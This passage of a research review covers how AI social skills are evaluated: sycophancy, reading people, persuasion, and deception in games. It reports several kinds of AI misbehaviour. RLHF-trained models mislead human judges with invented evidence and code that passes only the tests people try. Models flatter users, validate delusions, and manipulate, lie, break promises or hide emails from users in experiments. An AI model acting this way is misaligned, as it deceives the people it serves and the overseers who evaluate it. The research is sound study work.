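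Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more accurate or only more convincing. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how their verdicts changed after the models' training.

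| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted preference, learned from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading | Predicted verdicts of people checking arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

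The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try. In one example, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the untrained model's program.

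The people judging the answers didn't put in less effort after the models were trained. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to lie in what the training rewarded.

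The models were much smaller than today's, and companies now combine human ratings with other signals, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The models also misled people with arguments rather than compliments. But if careful people who were paid to find errors accepted more wrong answers from the models after this training, ordinary users are unlikely to lower their rating because of a mistake that flatters them.

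### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

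A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The thumbs ratings are a likely cause, but neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of its behaviour. In an A/B test, OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model felt its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

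OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. Despite a vague sense of unease, the company released the update because the results were good and users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

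OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call." It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when A/B results looked good.

The A/B test correctly measured what users liked in the short term. Testing more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. The expert testers noticed a problem even though they were chatting with the model themselves, which should have made them easier to flatter. This is only weak evidence for hands-on testing, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine.

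### How people rate advice that takes their side

Experiments show that the preference for agreement extends beyond one product. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but on average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

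The Decoder describes one of these exchanges, in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

In three further experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

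In the live chats, people who talked to the supportive model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined conflicts, participants wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a supportive one.

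Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chats and one of the other experiments, they were also 13 percent more willing to use the model again.

In the live chats, the supportive model's quality rating was 0.46 points higher than the critical model's. The study's margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the supportive model would beat a random rating of the critical one about 59 percent of the time. On a leaderboard, that could mean an Elo lead of roughly 64 points.

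The calculation probably overstates what flattery adds in practice, because the critical model was unusually harsh. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. The difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as liking for agreement. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may also have rated the critical model lower because it was wrong.

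### Ratings before and after regret

People usually rate advice before they find out how well it works. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could weaken a user's judgement by distorting beliefs about reality, replacing the user's value judgements, or taking over personal decisions and actions. An AI classifier assessed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down.

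In the table, "above" and "below" mean above or below the average share of thumbs up for all rated conversations. The frequencies come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Frequency of severe cases | Ratings of moderate and severe cases | Ratings when the user seemed to have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above | Above |
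| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above | Below |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above | Below |

In one common pattern, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to a partner or relative. Some users came back and said they regretted sending them, using phrases such as "it wasn't me." Ratings were low in cases like these, where the advice had visibly gone wrong.

Users whose beliefs had become distorted mostly showed no such regret. Some had told Claude that colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude had replied with words like "CONFIRMED." Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs. Most users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation, so from their point of view Claude had been right.

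These ratings don't prove that the harmful features made people like the conversations. Only some users give ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. People who rely on Claude for personal decisions may also be more grateful in general. The classifier came within one level of the human label more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement and had it answer each one 32 times. The answers that the preference model scored highest were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as the rest.

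This preference model therefore lacked the strong tilt in users' raw ratings, but training with it wouldn't have removed the behaviour. The result suggests that adding raw thumbs ratings to training, as OpenAI did in 2025, is riskier than using a preference model that also rewards honesty.

### Testing for sycophancy directly

A basic sycophancy test is much cheaper than a persuasion trial because it doesn't need new participants. Older tests check whether a model agrees with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. For the Reddit posts, Cheng and colleagues told each model to reply only with a verdict on whether the poster was to blame, then compared that verdict with the community's. Cost is therefore unlikely to explain why OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025.

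Advice without a fixed verdict is harder to score. Cheng and colleagues also collected 3,027 general requests for advice, with replies from people, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply endorsed the user's actions. Their rate of endorsement is:

**endorsement rate = replies that endorse / (replies that endorse + replies that reject)**

The human rate was 39 percent, and the models' average was 48 percent higher. Judging by the labels on the paper's chart, this probably means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 percent. The formula leaves out replies that didn't take a clear side, and for the typical model only 885 of the 3,027 replies counted. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted the excluded replies in various ways and report that the models still endorsed users far more often than people did.

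The Reddit test has a different weakness. The community had blamed every poster in the set, so a model that always blamed the user would get a perfect score. An evaluator should add posts in which the user was right, or describe the same conflict twice, once from each person's side. A model that tells both people they were right must be wrong at least once, so the evaluator can detect the error without knowing who was at fault.

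Published results are also out of date. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that sycophancy had declined from one generation of its models to the next but hadn't disappeared. It gave no scores. Neither source covers the leading models of late 2026. Cheng and colleagues have published their datasets, so anyone with access to a new model could run the same tests on it.

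Lower scores on such tests wouldn't necessarily mean that users are safer. The share of user-rated conversations that could weaken users' judgement rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the models, the people giving ratings or what people felt comfortable discussing. Users often asked Claude directly what to do or say, and a model can make a decision for someone without flattering them.

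### When users want warmth

Some people would object that users are entitled to like warmth. Someone whose father has just died may want comfort rather than a list of things they could have done differently. For a wedding speech or a bedtime story, the user's preference is the best available measure of quality. Ratings are useful even for factual questions because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. LMSYS also treats an answer's style as a legitimate part of what people prefer.

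This is a good argument for collecting preference ratings, but it doesn't justify rewarding sycophancy, because a model can be warm without agreeing. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested warmth and agreement separately by writing both supportive and critical replies in a friendly style and in a neutral one. Agreement raised people's ratings of quality, but the friendly style had no significant effect on those ratings, on how right people felt, or on how willing they were to apologize.

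Deciding what to do is harder when users do want agreement. An adult may choose to let a chatbot write their messages, just as many people let a doctor choose their treatment. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. A company that overrode every such wish would replace the user's judgement with its own. But what people want in the moment can conflict with what they want later, as it did for the users who regretted their messages.

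After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. One way to measure this would be to ask users a week later whether they were still glad they had followed the advice. Someone who had sent a message they regretted could then change their rating, but someone who still believed that their colleagues were stalking them would probably give Claude another thumbs up.

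## Testing how well models read people

A model has to work out what a user believes and feels to flatter them, or to comfort them without flattery. For example, a resident might type, "I suppose the council has already made up its mind about the street." A good reader would infer that the resident believes the decision is final, feels resigned and perhaps annoyed, and probably doesn't intend to go to the public meeting. The wording may also give clues to traits such as age or education.

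Tests of how well a model reads people are much cheaper to run than persuasion trials because the evaluator can usually write down the right answer in advance. It is harder to tell from a score how well the model would read an actual person in conversation.

### Stories about who knows what

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally didn't see the move will say she'll look for the marble in the basket.

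In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests of this kind without being trained for them. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics replied that the tests and their answers were common in the training data, so the models might have remembered them. On a later, harder test, GPT-4o scored slightly above chance.

FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether models can track who knows what in group conversations that people join and leave. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that Nathaniel knew about the trip because Josue had told the group.

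The strictest FANToM score counts a scenario only if the model answers every question about it correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 percent in 2023. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a 2026 rerun in which GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 percent. Graduate students in the original study scored 87.5 percent. This measure magnifies small differences in accuracy on individual questions. If a scenario had five questions and errors were independent, a model that got 92 percent of questions right would pass 66 percent of scenarios (0.92⁵), and a person who got 97 percent right would pass 86 percent.

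The comparison with 2023 is rough because the rerun used a fifth of the scenarios and replaced the original scoring software with an AI judge. Some of the errors are also debatable. In one scenario, Elena hears Collin describe a family tradition, and he later greets Nina as Elena. The model answered that Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. That is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena, but it is wrong according to the answer key.

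The models did better when they could choose between two stated beliefs than when they had to list everyone who knew something. People did about equally well in every format, as they would if they had one consistent picture of the conversation. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests don't check for such a picture, meaning a coherent model of how mental states cause behaviour. The paper found that GPT-4o lacked one, but GPT-4o was two years old by then.

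### Emotional-intelligence questionnaires

In tests of emotional intelligence, test-takers judge what someone is likely to feel or what would help them. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the correct choice is that Alfonso feels relief rather than joy, hope, regret or sadness.

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, scored on five emotional intelligence tests. The models averaged 81 percent, and people averaged 56 percent.

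The human scores came from earlier studies, mostly of university students, and other people may do better. On one test, the students averaged 52 percent, 26 points below the models. Later in the same project, British and American adults averaged 69 percent on a short version of that test. The two versions had different sets of questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the models' lead over ordinary adults may be smaller than 26 points.

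The models probably didn't get this result by memorizing the exact questions. Three of the tests have their full question lists online, and the models led by 18 to 26 points on those. They led by 30 points on a test of regulating one's own emotions, even though its questions are under copyright and so less likely to be in the training data. ChatGPT-4 could also write new versions of the tests, which people found about as hard overall as the originals.

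A more serious problem is that the questions give so much away. In one, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The text describes him as sad and desperate and lists five possible responses, with the correct one determined by a theory of conflict management. A model trained on text about such theories can do well without having to detect that anyone is upset. In a real chat, the colleague might only write that he's "a bit tired today," and the model would have to come up with its own response.

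### From written tests to live conversation

A model that correctly predicts how someone will respond may also fail to act on that prediction. For example, it might predict that a patient won't understand the word "idiopathic" and then use it anyway. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that many tests check only whether a model can predict what someone will do, and that evaluators should test whether it adjusts to people's behaviour over time.

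In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether better scores on written tests lead to better conversations. They took four methods known to raise scores on false-belief stories and applied them to GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Two methods changed the instructions, for example by telling the model to take the other person's perspective. The other two trained the model on theory-of-mind problems. The researchers adapted the methods so that the model took part in a conversation instead of reading someone else's story.

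They then compared the original and modified models in simulated conversations. Some had a practical goal, such as solving a mathematics problem, writing code or editing a document, and others involved counselling or emotional support. In a separate study, 100 people each chose a personal problem, such as a job crisis, and discussed it for three rounds. In each round they ranked replies from different versions of the model without knowing which was which. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

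| Measure | Original GPT-4o | Best modified version | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning | 83.2% | 83.4% | No |
| Overall counselling score | 7.37 | 7.58 | Yes |
| Overall emotional-support score | 7.36 | 7.54 | Yes |
| Average rank given by participants (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.53 | 2.43 | No |

Participants could barely tell the four versions apart, since the average ranks were close to the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The two kinds of training also lowered the small Llama model's scores for ethical conduct in the support conversations.

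Gong and colleagues conclude that gains on written tests don't reliably carry over to conversation. The results support this for the four methods but don't show that the tests are useless for comparing models. Gong and colleagues compared only versions of the same two models, both released in 2024, and a model that scores much higher than another might still be much better to talk to. The participants were also split between the two model families, so the study could have missed a modest preference. And solving a physics problem may require little understanding of the person who asked.

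The study is better evidence about training for a test. Students who practise old exam papers can raise their marks without learning much more of the subject. Likewise, a developer that trains a model on false-belief stories may raise its score with hardly any improvement that users notice.

### What a model can infer but doesn't mention

Scores can also be too low, because chat models may infer things about their users without mentioning them. This is clearest with personal traits. In a typical test item, the model reads a short comment and guesses something about the person who wrote it. In one example from *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025), the commenter remarks that "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here," and the model should infer that the commenter lives in Tokyo.

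In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished draft. It also recognized her from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. The columnist Megan McArdle had a similar experience with a 124-word passage from a eulogy (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?*, 2026). Stevens, a much less prominent writer, reported in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that Claude said it knew nothing about him when he asked, but reliably identified him from his writing.

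These are anecdotes about people who have published a lot under their own names. Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who hadn't, though it sometimes named other people in the same circle. Its explanations were often nonsense, so asking a model how it recognized someone is a poor way to study the skill.

The next version shows how easily a test could miss this ability. Stevens's follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused the task far more often and never identified him. One reader argued with it for four turns before it guessed, incorrectly, but it recognized the same reader from another text. Some readers thought Anthropic had trained the model to hide the skill, and others thought the model had become worse at it, but a refusal is consistent with both explanations.

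Systematic studies show that models can learn a great deal about people from text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, including links to their LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person from a summary of their posts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

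The agent searched for a match by combining details such as someone's job, city and hobbies, rather than by judging their character. Lermen and colleagues also point out that people who publish a link to their real identity are easier to find than most. But the result shows that users reveal much more than they may realize, and a persuader could use the same details.

There is also evidence that a model can hold information about an author without anyone asking for it. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a separate program that received only a model's internal state, the numbers the model keeps as it processes text, without the text itself. The program guessed the ages of 300 authors with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age every time. It also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always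 guessing the most common answer.

This doesn't show that the model would use the information in a conversation. The comments also came from SynthPAI, a collection that language models wrote while playing invented people, so they may fit stereotypes more closely than real people's comments do. However, *SPARC* (2026) describes a test on 520 real Reddit profiles, which found that models could infer personal information from what people wrote without having memorized the text.

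Stereotypes can make models confidently wrong about people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on texts that went against the usual link between formal writing and age. The models misjudged the writers' ages, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A model could therefore do well on average and still misjudge the age of a teenager who writes formally, which matters if a product relies on such guesses to protect children.

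### Whether knowing the person helps to persuade them

If reading people makes a model more persuasive, messages tailored to the recipient should work better than generic ones. Two well-known sets of experiments seem to have conflicting results.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had early versions of ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or values. For example, they asked for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic." Across seven studies with 1,788 people, 30 of the 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

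In the *Science* trial described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising political conversations. They gave the model the participant's opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that included such details, or had a second model use those details to choose each reply. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points out of 100 to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

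One difference is that Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found a message or how much they would pay, while the *Science* trial measured changes in opinion. People can rate a message highly without changing their minds, as the research on campaign messages showed. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one message per topic, matching raised the ratings but had no detectable effect on what people said they would pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) also found that people preferred political advertisements that suited their personality, but it too relied on ratings.

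The comparison message matters as well. Many of Matz and colleagues' studies compared a matching message with one for the opposite personality, so a positive result could mean that the match helped or that the mismatch hurt. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested both possibilities. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues, and the researchers measured how far each kind moved opinion relative to a control group:

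| Message | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader's true traits | 4.83 |
| Tailored to false traits | 3.12 |
| Not tailored | 6.20 |

True tailoring seems to help by 1.71 points (4.83 − 3.12) compared with false tailoring, but to hurt by 1.37 points compared with no tailoring. Neither difference was statistically significant, but an evaluator who made only the first comparison might conclude that tailoring helps, and one who made only the second might conclude that it hurts. False tailoring did do significantly worse than no tailoring. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found the same pattern with appeals for donations. Wrongly personalised messages did worst in both of its studies, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one.

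The choice of comparison doesn't explain everything, because personalised messages sometimes beat generic ones in Matz and colleagues' work too. People who saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more than those who saw a generic one, but the researchers found no significant effect for Nike trainers. A holiday advertisement has more to personalise, since it can offer nightlife to an extravert and museums to someone curious. On a political issue, the best argument may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also have predicted poorly what, say, a religious woman of 50 thinks about sanctions on China. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have used stereotypes that put readers off.

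Reading people may still help in a conversation, and neither set of experiments shows otherwise. In the *Science* trial, the model without a profile could still respond to everything the participant typed. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to that, and a model good at noticing doubts as they came up might not need one.

In a small experiment reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with GPT-4 Turbo about everyday opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received live data on the person's heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and in 12 of 46 without it. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the data.

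With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The two conditions also differed in their instructions, because Wei and colleagues told the model to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone only when it received the data. In a pilot study, that instruction alone rarely produced replies that judges saw as adapted to the person's emotions, so the data probably changed what the model wrote. But nobody checked whether the model had read the emotions correctly, and a more assertive style could have persuaded people even if every reading was wrong.

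## Testing negotiation, alliances and social moves within longer tasks

The persuasion trials paired one persuader with one person. That setup can also test haggling, but not alliance-building, which needs at least three parties. Suppose three councillors will decide on the street closure by majority vote. Ana wants the closure, Ben wants more parking permits and Chloe wants to cut spending. Ana can win by promising Ben her vote on permits next month. Chloe can then make Ben a better offer, and he has to judge which of them will keep her word. A test with only Ana and Ben would leave out the rival offer, and one that ended with the first vote would not show whether Ana kept her promise.

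Evaluators mostly test negotiation, alliance-building and other social skills with multiplayer games. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so evaluators have an answer key, which persuasion lacks, but they may learn little from the result about how the winner treated the other players.

### Cicero and the board game Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. They negotiate in private before each move, and their agreements are not binding. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning system. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league, and press reports praised its negotiating.

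In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Cicero won at Diplomacy by negotiating. They ran 24 games with players from Diplomacy forums, and Cicero won 20. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games with only average skill. Cicero also finished with more supply centres than people did, on average, whichever country it played.

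Before each round of talks, the players entered the moves they were planning. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient then made the suggested move and hadn't already planned it. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for Cicero's. The players knew a bot was taking part and became good at spotting it, which may have led some to ignore Cicero's advice.

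In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played each other, and three of the seven could send messages. Messages about game moves, the most useful kind, gained a player about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages from old games did, a difference that could be due to chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 more centres. Cicero therefore seems to have won mainly through its planning.

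### What a win rate hides

An evaluator can estimate what talking adds by running the same game with and without messages:

**contribution of talk = win rate with messages − win rate in silence**

Suppose model A wins 46 percent of its games when players can send messages and 34 percent when they can't, while model B wins 40 percent with messages and 18 percent without. Messaging adds 12 percentage points to A's win rate and 22 to B's. A ranking by wins would put A first, although B gains more from messaging.

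The comparison needs many games. With 100 games of each kind, the margin of error on A's 12-point gain is more than 13 points, so the gain could be chance. With 1,000 of each kind, the margin is about 4 points. Even a real gain might not come from charm, because messages also let allies coordinate their moves, and A might benefit from opponents revealing their plans.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for two models in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Their software lets language models play Diplomacy without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small Mistral model, and its score combined the years it survived, its supply centres and a bonus for winning early.

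With messages, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 scored almost the same, at 41.2 and 40.6. Without messages, o3 led by a statistically significant 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 maintained such good relations with its allies that it became less likely to take their territory. Kimi-K2 may also have gained from talking, but the paper reports only the gap between the two models without messages. Either way, the scores with messages don't show this difference in how the models play.

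Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. When told to play much more aggressively, the small Mistral model won nine games in ten as France, up from three.

### Recent rankings

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) tested 49 models in 999 games modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play each game under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, address the group and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a model that survives by betraying others may lose their votes. The table shows five of the models, each of which would win about 14 percent of its games by chance.

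| Model | Games | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 152 | 68 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 249 | 77 | 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 249 | 69 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 268 | 58 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 270 | 37 | 14% |

Some models faced stronger opponents than others, so Murphy also estimated a skill value, λ (lambda), for each:

**chance that a model wins = its λ / the sum of all seven players' λ**

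GPT-5.5 has a λ of 5.64. Against six opponents with a λ of 1 each, it would win 48 percent of the time (5.64 / 11.64).

Part of that lead may come from who was voting. When the two finalists came from different companies, a finalist got more votes from its own company's models than from others, by 8.3 percentage points on average and 15.7 for OpenAI's. The four highest-ranked models were all from OpenAI. The finalists were anonymous, so voters may have preferred a familiar style. The game also had no silent version for comparison, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's success came from talking.

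Werewolf, also known as Mafia, tests deception more directly. A hidden minority tries to avoid suspicion while the other players try to identify them and vote them out. Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle added a Werewolf ranking to their Game Arena in February 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two places (Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). The Decoder reported that GPT-5 came first after 210 games in a 2025 ranking by the French startup Foaster. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* rates each model separately as a wolf and as a villager, which is useful because a single rating could hide the fact that a model lies well but believes everyone else. None of these rankings covers the leading models of late 2026.

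A ranking can also reward something other than social skill. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a contest in which 944 AI agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. In the Mafia game, a few agents made so many invalid moves that a high rank could reflect surviving other players' errors as much as good strategy. The results were easier to interpret in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where agents talk before each privately decides whether to cooperate or betray the others.

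### Scoring promises, lies and accusations

Some researchers score how players treat one another during a game. Duffy and colleagues used one AI judge to find the promises France made and another to check whether France's next orders kept them. Over eight games per model, the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. Models broke 60 to 78 percent of promises to join or support an attack, but only 10 to 30 percent of promises to stay neutral.

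Some broken promises may have been mistakes rather than betrayals, because the game rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid and the judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Promises of neutrality may also be easier to keep, since they often require doing nothing.

The players' impressions are no more reliable. In the games with Cicero, people marked 14.4 percent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. Yet the software that compared messages with moves found that Cicero broke commitments to people less often than people did to one another, in 0.76 percent of messages compared with 1.5 percent. But only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real.

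An evaluator can also measure the effect of a single remark. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) describes a Werewolf test that records what observing models believe about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation. The test can detect an accusation that shifts suspicion even if the accuser later loses the game.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found that in 1,100 games of Among Us, another game with hidden traitors, models mostly deceived by being evasive instead of telling outright lies. They did this more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win, so evaluators looking only at win rates would have missed most of this behaviour.

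Human games give some idea of which tactics might help. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a model to label eight tactics in online games between people. Players who discussed moves, built rapport or gave reasons tended to gain more supply centres, with correlations of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18. The other five tactics, including apologies and compliments, also correlated positively with gains. This may be partly because players in a strong position have more allies to write to. Models used a different mix of tactics from people, though training on human games brought their mix closer to that of people.

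### Manipulation in six settings

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran 13,590 scenarios to find out whether a model that manipulates in one setting also does so in others. They tested six models in six settings and varied the incentive, the difficulty of succeeding honestly, and the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it.

| Setting | What the researchers scored | Strongest influence |
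|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over 100 tokens | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10 percent | Penalty for lying |
| Village commons | Share of tokens kept out of a common pool | Instructions |
| Email inbox | Hiding messages on an unwelcome topic from the user | Instructions |
| Debate | Moving jurors at least 10 points towards the model's side | Jurors' starting beliefs |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers to a buyer | Quality of the product |
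| Hiring committee | Bias towards a candidate the model was secretly linked to | Quality of the candidates |

In the village commons, six agents receive 20 tokens each round and decide how many to put into a pool, which grows and is then shared equally. If the pool grows by 50 percent and everyone contributes everything, each ends the round with 30 tokens. If one agent keeps its 20 while the others contribute everything, it ends with 45 and the others with 25.

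Zaman and colleagues explain the results by what a model could misrepresent. In bargaining, the commons and the inbox, they classed the manipulation as being about the model's own commitments or actions, and instructions or real penalties had the most influence. When the penalty for lying in bargaining exceeded the possible gain, five of the models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. In debate, sales and the committee, models could misrepresent facts, and difficulty mattered most, since a seller with a good product, for example, has little reason to mislead anyone.

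The researchers added the inbox after forming this explanation, and the predictions they registered in advance proved correct. The general rule is still tentative because it rests on six settings. A test that allowed for similarities between results from the same setting gave a p-value of 0.106, which is not significant by the usual standard.

The models' rankings hardly carried over between settings, with an average rank correlation of only 0.055 across the first five. When permitted to manipulate, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 99.7 percent of its tokens in the commons but gave misleading or false answers to only about 19 percent of the buyer's questions. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. With only six models, the study would probably have detected a strong general tendency but could easily have missed a weak one. Some disagreement between the rankings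 is also to be expected, because the debate score measures success with the jurors, while most of the others measure how often or how far a model misbehaves.

Neither the committee score nor the commons score measures alliance-building, although both tasks involve a group. The committee score comes from the model's private ratings before the discussion starts. The researchers also tried to score the discussion with software, but dropped it when it matched human labels only 76.9 percent of the time. In the commons, agents could send private messages and accuse one another of free-riding, but the main score counts only tokens. Even in a study of manipulation, the main scores left out much of the social behaviour because it was harder to score.

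### Social pressure in a hacking test

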